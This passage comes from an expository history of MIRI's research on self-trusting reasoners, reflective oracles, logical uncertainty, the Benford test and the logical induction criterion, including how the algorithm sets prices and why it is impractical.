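The theorem also requires a form of continuity. If a series of assignments Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub>, … approaches Q, and members of f(Q<sub>1</sub>), f(Q<sub>2</sub>), … approach some assignment R, then R must belong to f(Q). Open intervals guarantee this. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Q<sub>n</sub>(φ) from some point on, so all members of those later sets assign probability 1 to the corresponding statement, and R does too. With closed intervals, the argument would fail, because Q(φ) could equal an endpoint while every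 Q<sub>n</sub>(φ) lay outside the interval. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues used continuity again to build logical inductors.

### What the result left open

When MIRI released the draft, nobody had worked out how an agent could use these probabilities to approve a successor. The proof shows only that a suitable assignment exists, not how to find it, and no program could calculate one. A program that calculated P to within 0.1 would return at least 0.9 for every sentence that T proves and at most 0.1 for every sentence that T refutes. Logicians already knew that no program can separate the two groups in this way for a consistent theory that includes arithmetic.

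Because these probabilities are coherent, the result also does not cover what a reasoner should believe after only an hour of thinking.

The reasoner also can't give probability 1 to the general claim that it satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence, even though it does. Soares notes that a contradiction would follow if it could. This resembles the limit in Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the move to probability was supposed to soften.

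*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, extends this limit. A coherent reasoner that satisfies the principle must give probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy a version of the principle stated inside the language. The post grew out of an attempt, made with Christiano and Fallenstein, to give this claim positive probability so that the reasoner could assume it, update its other beliefs and repeat the process to gain more self-trust. A probability of zero rules this out. In the comments, readers considered a small fixed error in the inner principle, but one recalled that Christiano had a proof that this also fails when the error is small enough.

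### The procrastination paradox returns

Fallenstein analysed the return of the paradox in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, a brief technical report that MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced in May 2014. Fallenstein and Soares cite the report for their claim about the system of Christiano and colleagues. That claim doesn't extend to every agent that uses probabilities.

The failure can arise in an endless line of agents that all use the same reflective probabilities P. Each agent presses the button if the probability that some later agent presses it is below 0.9, and otherwise does nothing.

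1. Suppose that for one of the agents, the probability of a later press is below 0.9.
2. It is also below 0.9 for the next agent, because any press after the next agent also comes after this one.
3. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the claim in line 2, and so to the claim that the next agent presses the button.
4. The probability of a later press is therefore 1, which contradicts line 1.

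So every agent assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to a later press, and no agent presses the button. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 or raising it to 0.99 makes no difference. As with the proof-based agents, nonstandard models let the agents hold these beliefs without contradiction.

Fallenstein's step depends on earlier work more clearly than any step before it, because it used the paradox to test the probabilistic system and so needed both. The draft on probabilistic reflection came out in March 2013, nine months before Yudkowsky's note on the paradox, but the two could have appeared in either order, and different people could have worked on them at the same time. Together they therefore add less to the serial depth than a chronological list of results would suggest.

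### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano then applied the same technique to computer programs in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. No oracle can predict the output of every program that can consult it, because a program could query the oracle for a prediction of the program's own output and then do the opposite.

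A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities instead. The programs, which the paper calls machines, can flip coins as well as consult the oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For a machine that always stops, the rules are as follows:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
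- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the machine would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, so the oracle must answer yes half the time. This machine corresponds to the sentence G, and the oracle's random answers correspond to the reasoner's uncertainty about whether P('G') is slightly above or slightly below 1/2. A fixed-point argument again shows that one oracle can meet these conditions for all machines at once.

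Reflective oracles are useful in game theory because players have to predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who could predict the other's choice with certainty would always win, so the players can't both be perfect predictors. Players who consult a reflective oracle can still choose the best action given what they expect. Each ends up choosing heads half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

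Researchers still use the device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies it to players who may know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. The paper constructs a class of strategies that a program can approximate by revising its answers until they settle, although there may be no way to tell when they have settled. Even when the players don't know the game, some of these strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium.

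Reflective oracles didn't remove the procrastination paradox. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may press it or not if the probability is 1. The oracle's answers are consistent only if this probability is 1 for every agent, so the rule allows every agent to do nothing.

Fallenstein suggested limiting agents to goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, much like the discounting that worked for proof-based agents. A commenter on the post asked whether anyone would accept the implication that a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

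### Logical uncertainty was already under study

What the researchers wrote, and when they wrote it, gives little support to the idea that these gaps led them to logical uncertainty. The idea is plausible because the 2013 result gave them probabilities that only a reasoner with unlimited time could hold, so finding probabilities for a reasoner with limited time would seem the obvious next task.

Christiano and his co-authors built their result on coherent probabilities, which were already decades old. Other researchers were also working on probabilities for logical sentences shortly before the 2013 draft. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* appeared in September 2012, two months before MIRI's first workshop on the Löbian obstacle.

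Abram Demski had considered combining probability with self-reference even earlier. In an August 2009 message to an online group, *Self-referential probability theory*, he reported that Matthias Heger had found a flaw in one of his arguments. With the flaw corrected, a self-referential theory of probability seemed to escape the simplest form of the liar paradox. Demski hoped that such a system could climb Tarski's hierarchy of languages by learning about itself over time.

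At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Demski and Will Sawin of Princeton also wrote a report on computable probability distributions, which MIRI (2014) released seventeen months later. The draft on probabilistic reflection had appeared four months before the workshop, so its lack of a computable version may have encouraged their work. Fallenstein's report on procrastination is an unlikely cause, because MIRI announced it ten months after the workshop.

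Christiano turned to bounded reasoners in *Non-omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, which MIRI announced in *New report* (June 2014). He proposed a practical algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. According to his abstract, the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency for such a reasoner without losing useful inferences. The abstract doesn't mention self-trust or successors. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also lists logical uncertainty under its own heading, separate from reasoning about smarter successors.

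The work on reflection may still have encouraged some of these people to spend more time on logical uncertainty, since Christiano and Demski each worked on both. But researchers didn't need the failures of probabilistic reflection to discover the problem, and at least some of the work on it could have happened in parallel.

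## Two partial answers to logical uncertainty, and how each fell short

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A machine inside carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability, listing the possible machines, giving each one a weight, and adding up the weights of those that send the ball to the left. Someone who has the complete plans may still not know where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Probability theory assumes that this person does know, because the answer follows from the plans.

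Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, doesn't solve this problem. A coherent reasoner already gives probability 1 to every provable sentence, so it learns nothing when it finds a proof. An incoherent reasoner can learn from a proof, but probability theory doesn't specify what it should believe beforehand. Coherence requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. One possible repair is to relax this rule so that it applies only after the reasoner has proved the implication. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, this still leaves open which probabilities to assign before the proof.

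Mathematicians often guess whether statements they haven't proved are true. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. A reasonable probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>. Mathematicians can also hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. The seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 was prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1, but the rest of his arithmetic was still useful.

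Two lines of work tried to define what makes a guess of this kind good. One studied the probabilities a reasoner should approach as it thinks for longer and longer, and the other studied what it should guess when it has to answer soon.

### Demski's prior

Limit coherence is the property that probabilities revised over time converge to coherent ones. No program can calculate coherent probabilities for arithmetic, but a program can produce a series of estimates that get closer to them. Demski showed how in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner starts with before it sees any evidence, and Demski built his by generating theories at random:

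1. Start with an empty list of sentences, or with a chosen set of axioms.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely than longer ones.
3. If the sentence contradicts the list, discard it. Otherwise, add it.
4. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up on the list. These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent list, so the process eventually adds it, and its probability is 1. For any sentence A, the process eventually adds exactly one of A and its negation, so their probabilities sum to 1.

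Jeremy Hahn's write-up of a MIRI workshop called this proposal the closest to satisfactory. The write-up gives a sentence of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Suppose A has 10 symbols, its negation has 11, and no other sentence affects the outcome. The process is then twice as likely to draw A as its negation, so A has probability 2/3.

Nobody can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation builds many random lists, ending each one when it has added either A or its negation. It searches the first list briefly for contradictions and each later list a little longer. When it finds a contradiction, it removes the last sentence and continues. The estimate is the fraction of lists that contain A. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so undetected contradictions become rarer as the searches get longer,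 and the estimate converges to the probability of A under the exact process.

This says little about the estimate at any particular moment. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a program could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. For a claim about the output of a long calculation, the program might give a sensible answer only after running the calculation, when an estimate is no longer needed. Demski's approximation is less arbitrary. It treats a theorem with a very long proof like any other open sentence, and Demski expected the probability of a general claim to rise as the program confirmed more of its instances, but said he couldn't make this precise without further assumptions. His estimates also depend on the lengths of sentences, which are unrelated to how often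 a digit of π is a 7.

Demski also conceded a weakness that remains in the limit. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Under Demski's prior, a reasoner that verifies this for more and more even numbers doesn't have to approach certainty that it holds for all of them. The sentence "some even number is a counterexample" may be consistent with every instance that anyone could check, because in a nonstandard model the counterexample could be one of the extra numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. The process therefore always has some chance of drawing that sentence and keeping it.

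### What no computable method can do

Sawin and Demski studied this weakness at the MIRI workshop in July 2013 and found that removing it has a price. Their result concerns two kinds of sentence:

- A Π<sub>1</sub> sentence states that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture is an example.
- A Π<sub>2</sub> sentence states that every number has a partner such that the pair passes a test of this sort. The twin prime conjecture is an example: for every n, there is a pair of primes larger than n that differ by 2.

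According to the abstract MIRI published, if a reasoner becomes certain of every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence and its probabilities meet some plausible coherence conditions, it must assign arbitrarily low probabilities, in the limit, to some short true Π<sub>2</sub> sentences.

A short argument shows why a computable method can't avoid this:

1. Suppose that a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence is false. Then some number n has no partner. "n has no partner" is a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so the reasoner gives it probability 1 in the limit.
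2. This rules out the Π<sub>2</sub> sentence, so by coherence its probability is 0. The same goes for every false Π<sub>2</sub> sentence.
3. Now suppose that every true Π<sub>2</sub> sentence had a probability of at least 1 per cent. A program could then follow the reasoner's estimates and answer "true" whenever the current estimate was above half a per cent. It might change its answer a few times, but it would eventually settle on the right one.
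4. Logicians already knew that no program can do this for all Π<sub>2</sub> sentences. So some true ones must have a probability below 1 per cent, and the argument works just as well for any other threshold.

A computable method therefore can't both learn every true general law from its instances and give every more complicated truth a probability above zero. Demski's prior gives every sentence consistent with the axioms a probability above zero, because the process might draw that sentence first. The prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* does learn general laws from their instances, and Soares and Fallenstein call it desirable. But they note, citing Sawin and Demski, that no program can approximate it.

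The result also bears on self-trust. "No number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1" is a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so a reasoner that became certain of every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence would come to believe its own axioms are consistent, which it can't prove. Sawin and Demski showed what a computable reasoner would have to give up to reach that certainty.

### From combining probabilities to the Benford test

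The second line of work began with Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he traces his interest to June 2013, when he wrote a post about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. He wanted an agent to be able to hold separate probabilities for two claims, then merge them if the claims turned out to be logically equivalent. He isn't sure he had all of this in mind when he wrote the post, but he did within a year. In describing how he started, he doesn't mention the Löbian obstacle or the procrastination paradox.

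Garrabrant first proposed a method of repeated correction. Whenever the probabilities of a set of sentences should have summed to 1 but didn't, the method shifted them towards that total. In December 2013 he described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a clever person at a local meetup. Demski replied that it was either wrong or equivalent to his own proposal. Garrabrant now thinks Demski was right and had the better proposal. He also considers the meeting very lucky, because almost nobody else was working on the problem.

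In April 2014 the two of them started a local group to work on logical uncertainty, the first of the MIRI-supported workshops called MIRIx. *The Two Update Problem Part 1* describes their aim as finding "random extensions", reasonable probability distributions over the sentences that a set of axioms leaves undecided. They eventually gave up on Garrabrant's method because some observations could drastically lower a probability in a way they found unacceptable. Another early prior of this kind, described in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, assigns probabilities that score as well as possible when an adversary picks the true model. Its author rated it well below Demski's prior.

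In August 2014, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and presented the abandoned proposal to Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. During the visit, the group discussed what probability to give the claim that some very late digit is 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed the Benford test to his group in Los Angeles.

The visit is the clearest link between the work on self-trust and the Benford test, since all four people he met had worked on the Löbian obstacle or probabilistic reflection. But the history records only a conversation about digits from the visit, and the test doesn't use any result about self-trust or Demski's prior.

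### The Benford test

The test is named after Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. According to the law, the first digit is d with probability log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.30103 for d = 1. The powers of 3 provably follow the law in the long run, and six of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1.

The test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to calculate. The function 3↑<sup>n</sup>k starts with ordinary powers, so 3↑<sup>1</sup>k is 3<sup>k</sup>. Each higher level repeats the operation of the level below:

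- 3↑<sup>1</sup>3 = 3<sup>3</sup> = 27.
- 3↑<sup>2</sup>3 = 3<sup>27</sup> = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑<sup>3</sup>3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑<sup>3</sup>3. The digit is fixed, but someone who has to answer quickly can do no better than to treat the number as a typical power of 3 and assign probability 0.30103 to its first digit being 1. A program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 is a 1" approaches 0.30103 as n grows. The program's time limit may grow very quickly, but 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 eventually outgrows any limit that the test allows. Nobody has proved that these numbers follow Benford's law, but the test would work as well with any other sequence that does and that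 grows fast enough.

The two lines of work take different limits. Demski followed the probability of one sentence as the program ran for longer. The Benford test takes the limit along a sequence of different sentences, each given a single probability within the program's allotted time. The 2016 conference version of the paper, by Garrabrant and colleagues, explains why the difference matters. If a question belongs to a class whose answer has been yes 25 per cent of the time, a quick estimate should be close to 0.25. Demski's kind of limit doesn't test for this, because the probability of each such question ends up at 0 or 1 anyway.

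A programmer could pass the basic test by writing 0.30103 into the program. The generalised version prevents this by requiring the right answer for every sequence that looks like the flips of a biased coin. The overall frequency of true sentences isn't enough to identify such a sequence. If the sentences alternate between true and false, half of them are true, but a simple program could pick out all the true ones by taking every second sentence, so 1/2 would be a poor answer.

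The paper calls a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p if no quick program can find a subsequence like that. More exactly, every sentence in it must be provable or refutable, and a quick program must be able to recognise which sentences belong. Then take any quick program, k bits long, that selects some of the sentences. Let r be the fraction of the first m selected sentences that are true. There must be a constant c, the same for all programs, such that

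|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks as m grows, so the frequency in every selection must approach p. It shrinks just slowly enough that real coin flips would meet the condition with probability 1. Longer programs are allowed more deviation because there are more of them, and some would fit the early flips by luck.

### How the 2015 algorithm passes

Garrabrant's group tried repeatedly for six months to find something that passed the test, without success. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that he describes as "really hacky and ugly". He expected writing it up to be a chore, so he decided to ask MIRI for a summer job to do it, and became a contractor instead.

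The algorithm predicts whether a sentence is true by finding a reference class, meaning a group of similar sentences whose truth it can already check. To assign a probability to the Nth sentence in a list of all sentences, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the short programs that quickly accept the sentence. Each program defines a class that contains the sentence, such as "claims that the first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 is a 1".
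2. For each pair of classes X and Y, it goes through the earlier sentences that belong to both and looks for a proof or refutation of each. It stops at the first one that it can't settle in the time allowed. Let Q be the number of sentences it has settled and F the fraction of them that are true.
3. For each candidate probability P, it gives the pair a penalty. This is either the length of X in bits or |F − P| · √Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)), whichever is larger.
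4. For each P and Y, it finds the X with the smallest penalty. The score of P is the largest of these penalties over all choices of Y.
5. It outputs the P with the lowest score.

X is the proposed reference class, and the algorithm favors simple ones. It uses Y to check that no part of X has a noticeably different frequency.

To see why this works, suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the penalty low for every Y, because every quick selection from the pattern has a frequency near p. If P is far from p, choosing Y = Z makes the penalty high for every X. A complicated X is penalised for its length, while a simple X is penalised because the sentences it shares with Z have a frequency near p, not P, and this penalty grows with the number of sentences checked. So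 as N increases, only values of P close to p can have the lowest score.

The algorithm tries every pair of short programs on every earlier sentence, so it is far too slow to be useful. It was meant to show that a program can meet the standard in principle, for all the mathematics that ZFC can express.

### Why the probability of one sentence may not settle

After his first MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant noticed that the algorithm's probability for a single sentence didn't obviously converge. The algorithm assigns each sentence only one probability, so Garrabrant and colleagues study convergence across the equivalent sentences ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. Each comes later in the list than the one before, so the algorithm has more time for it.

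If ψ is provable, every sentence in the chain is true, so the chain is an irreducible pattern with probability 1 and the algorithm's answers approach 1. If ψ is refutable, they approach 0 in the same way. But if the axioms don't settle ψ, they don't settle any other sentence in the chain, so the algorithm has no proved or refuted sentences there to learn from. The chain then isn't an irreducible pattern, and the proof doesn't show that the algorithm's choices of reference class at different stages lead to the same answer.

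Demski's prior had been designed for these sentences. A method judged in the limit can wait for proofs and refutations, so the only hard cases are sentences that have neither. Each line of work had therefore solved the part of the problem that the other left out. The 2015 paper ends with two open questions. The first is whether one program could both pass the generalised Benford test and converge on every sentence, and the second is whether that program's limits could also be coherent. Garrabrant changed his framework so that it could describe both algorithms, and his next goal was to find a single method with both properties.

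### Inductive coherence

At a MIRI summer programme in July 2015, Garrabrant defined inductive coherence as a step towards this goal. It strengthens limit coherence by requiring a program's probabilities to reflect logical relations between claims before the program can prove them. For example, suppose a calculation f(n) outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" can't both be true, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1 even when f(n) would take too long to run.

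Let M<sub>n</sub>(φ) be the program's probability for φ at stage n. In the definition by Garrabrant and colleagues, a sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program can write out the nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) converges.
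- Take three quickly computable sequences such that, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> is true, even if they don't prove which one. Then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) + M<sub>n</sub>(ψ<sub>n</sub>) + M<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 1.

Most of the definition's strength comes from the last condition. Suppose that every φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, and let ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> both be contradictions. The three probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit, and those of the contradictions approach 0, so M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 1. This holds even if the proofs get longer so quickly that the program never finds most of them in time. Limit coherence also follows, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable.

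Garrabrant had the definition but no algorithm that satisfied it. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior satisfied the definition. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* credits the modification to Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant. The modified process draws random programs instead of sentences, and treats each program's output as a list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with what the process has accepted so far, it adds all of them at once.

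This change lets the process learn patterns, because one short program can print an endless sequence of theorems that the original version had to draw one at a time. With enough draws, the process will almost certainly pick that program and accept all the theorems together, including those whose proofs it is far from being able to find. It can also accept programs that print false sentences, but it throws them out when it finds a contradiction.

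But the modified prior didn't solve the problem that the Benford test had posed. Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to give a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that a very late digit of π is a 7, because the definition of inductive coherence covers logical relations between sentences, such as equivalence, and a frequency of one in ten isn't such a relation. In April 2016 their paper stated that it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two approaches. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* also gives an argument, which it admits is incomplete, that the modified prior loses some of the good behaviour of standard methods for predicting observations.

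### Sleeping experts

Garrabrant made more progress from the other direction. In November 2015 he presented a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It uses sleeping experts, a machine learning technique that combines the predictions of many hypotheses and lets each one "sleep", or make no prediction, on some days. For example, a hypothesis about the first digits of powers of 3 can predict those digits and sleep through all other questions.

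He also noticed that reflective oracles could produce some of the same behaviour. A hypothesis with access to the overall prediction can copy it on any day when it has no prediction of its own, so that day's result doesn't count for or against it. This is a link to the earlier work on self-reference, but sleeping experts already provided the same effect.

Garrabrant joined MIRI full time in December 2015. Around then he devised a stronger version of the Benford test, which his new algorithm failed. He thought that passing this test would bring the algorithm closer to limit coherence. In January 2016 he found an algorithm that passed, with the help of a lemma Jessica Taylor had proved for a separate project. He still had no method that both passed the Benford test and converged to coherent probabilities, but in February he had the idea that produced one.

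## How the two partial answers were combined into logical induction

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that passing the Benford test and converging to coherent probabilities were both cases of one condition. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he imagined a gambler who starts with a finite amount of money, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day and bets whenever they want. The condition is that no such gambler can win without limit. One kind of gambler can beat a reasoner that fails the Benford test, and another kind can beat one whose probabilities don't become coherent.

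Betting was already a standard way to justify the laws of probability. In the early twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that a rational person should never accept a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose money. But a reasoner can avoid every Dutch book only if it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant's condition is weaker because it allows finite losses, and the final version considers only gamblers with limited time to think. When a reader of the history asked how important the Dutch book arguments had been in suggesting the idea, the answer was a guess of somewhere between "very" and "crucially".

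### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 has to buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents. The definition uses three objects:

- A market is a computable sequence P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, …, where P<sub>n</sub> gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1 on day n.
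- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite lists of sentences, each of which includes the one before. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a betting strategy that buys and sells shares in sentences at the reasoner's current prices. For each day n, it specifies how many shares of each sentence to trade, depending on all the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

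A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the definition values those shares separately in each plausible world. A world is a way of labelling every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence on that day's list is labelled true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

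Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5 by then. The trader gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the deductive process. The reasoner that sets the prices may use far more computing time than any trader. The definition of an efficient trader can also be adjusted. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter limit on the traders' time would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

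### Two bets against a bad reasoner

The first bet profits from incoherent prices in the same way as the tickets on the digit of π. If the market prices a sentence and its negation at $0.45 each, a trader can pay 90 cents for a pair of shares worth $1, and can do this every day without risk. If both prices were $0.55, the trader could gain the same 10 cents by selling the pair.

This trader doesn't have to wait for a proof, and it profits even if the axioms never settle the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example with two sentences. The axioms can't prove either one, but they do prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once it is proved that at least one sentence is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. This kind of bet covers the undecided sentences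 that the 2015 algorithm for the Benford test could not learn about.

The second bet makes money against a reasoner that fails the Benford test. Suppose the market prices each sentence "the first digit of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 is a 1" at 0.20, when about 30 per cent of them are true. Each share costs 20 cents and pays about 30 cents on average, for a gain of about 10 cents. For a smaller example, take the first twenty ordinary powers of 3 and buy one share for each, betting that it begins with a 1. At the same price, the twenty shares would cost $4. Six of the powers do begin with a 1, so the shares would pay $6, for a profit of $2.

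A single share of this kind can lose money, so the trader has to limit its risk. If it bought a share every day and the proofs were slow to arrive, then after 1,000 days there could be a plausible world in which all its shares were worthless and it had lost $200. Its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't exploit the market. The trader can avoid this by waiting to learn the result of each bet before making the next. If its average gain then approaches 10 cents, its winnings grow without limit while its worst loss is finite. This works only if the sentences it bets on under this schedule are true as often as the rest, which is what it means for the sequence to look random to any fast method.

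### Why traders must bet continuously

The reasoner has to set today's prices knowing that traders will respond to them. Some traders make this impossible. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 0.5", and consider a trader that buys one share of χ if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise.

- If the price is below 0.5, χ is true. The trader pays less than 50 cents for a share worth $1.
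- If the price is 0.5 or more, χ is false. The trader receives at least 50 cents for a share worth nothing.

The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price, so there is no safe price for the reasoner to set.

Now suppose that the trader changes its order gradually as the price changes. At a price of x it buys 10 × (0.5 − x) shares, where a negative number means it sells. It buys half a share at 0.45, sells half a share at 0.55, and doesn't trade at 0.5, so 0.5 is a safe price. A small error in the price also costs very little. At 0.499 the trader buys a hundredth of a share and gains about half a cent. A safe price would still exist if the trader reacted much more sharply, as long as its order never jumped.

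Jessica Taylor was the first to suggest using continuity, when Garrabrant described his idea at the MIRI office. She had co-written the 2015 paper on reflective oracles, which avoid the same kind of contradiction by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold. That same day, she and Garrabrant proved that some market is safe from every continuous gambler. They also had to check that continuous gamblers were enough, since excluding gamblers whose bets change suddenly could have made a bad reasoner safe too. They found that a market safe from continuous gamblers still passes the Benford test and has coherent limits. Garrabrant said "the meat of logical induction" was then done.

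This is the clearest case so far in which work on self-reference supplied part of a later solution. Taylor took the technique from work on reflective oracles, but continuity and fixed-point theorems were much older, so the group might have found it without reflective oracles.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm in the paper has three parts. The first, the market maker, takes a single trader's strategy and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

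Suppose we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. If the result is above 1 we replace it with 1, and if it is below 0 we replace it with 0. This rule is continuous because the trader's strategy is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument about a graph crossing the diagonal to many prices at once, then guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under the adjustment. There are three ways for a price to stay the same:

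- The trader doesn't trade the sentence.
- The price is 1 and the trader is buying, so it pays $1 for something worth at most $1.
- The price is 0 and the trader is selling, so it receives nothing for something that may cost it $1.

The trader can't make a profit in any of these cases, whichever sentences are true. The exact fixed point may include irrational numbers, which a program can't write as fractions, so the market maker searches for fractions close enough that the trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n. The trader's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1.

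The market maker handles only one trader and the criterion covers infinitely many, so the other two parts combine them all into one. Simply adding up their trades wouldn't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. The budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. If the trader has $2 left in some plausible world and its next trade could lose $5 there, the budgeter reduces the trade to two-fifths of its size. If the trader's original strategy would already have lost the whole budget, the budgeter stops it from trading. The budgeter doesn't affect a trader that never risks losing b dollars.

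The trading firm then builds the combined trader. There is no general way to tell whether a program is efficient, so the firm pairs every program with every possible time limit of the right form and cuts the program off when its time runs out. The resulting list includes every efficient trader, and on day n the firm uses the first n. The budget each trader needs is also unknown, so the firm runs a copy of each with every whole-number budget. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>.

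With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its copies has a large enough budget to do so too, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains. Because those gains are unlimited, the firm's share is too, so the firm also exploits the market.

Each day, the algorithm passes the trading firm's strategy to the market maker, which sets the prices. The firm's total gain always stays below $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

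### Why the algorithm is impractical

The market maker finds its prices by brute force, going through all finite lists of sentences and fractional prices until one works. To test a list, it calculates the firm's gain for every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 sentences, there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

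A faster search wouldn't solve every difficulty. The price of every theorem approaches 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can say how long this takes for any given theorem. A program could use such a formula to find out whether any given sentence was a theorem. It would search for a proof while also watching the price after the times given by the formula. If the sentence was a theorem, the program would eventually find a proof. If not, the price would approach some number below 1, and would eventually be lower than the formula allows for a theorem. The program would therefore get an answer for every sentence, but logicians already knew that no program can do this.

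The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any single day. If someone took a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to zero, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount from one day's mistakes. Every theorem about logical inductors therefore describes what happens eventually.

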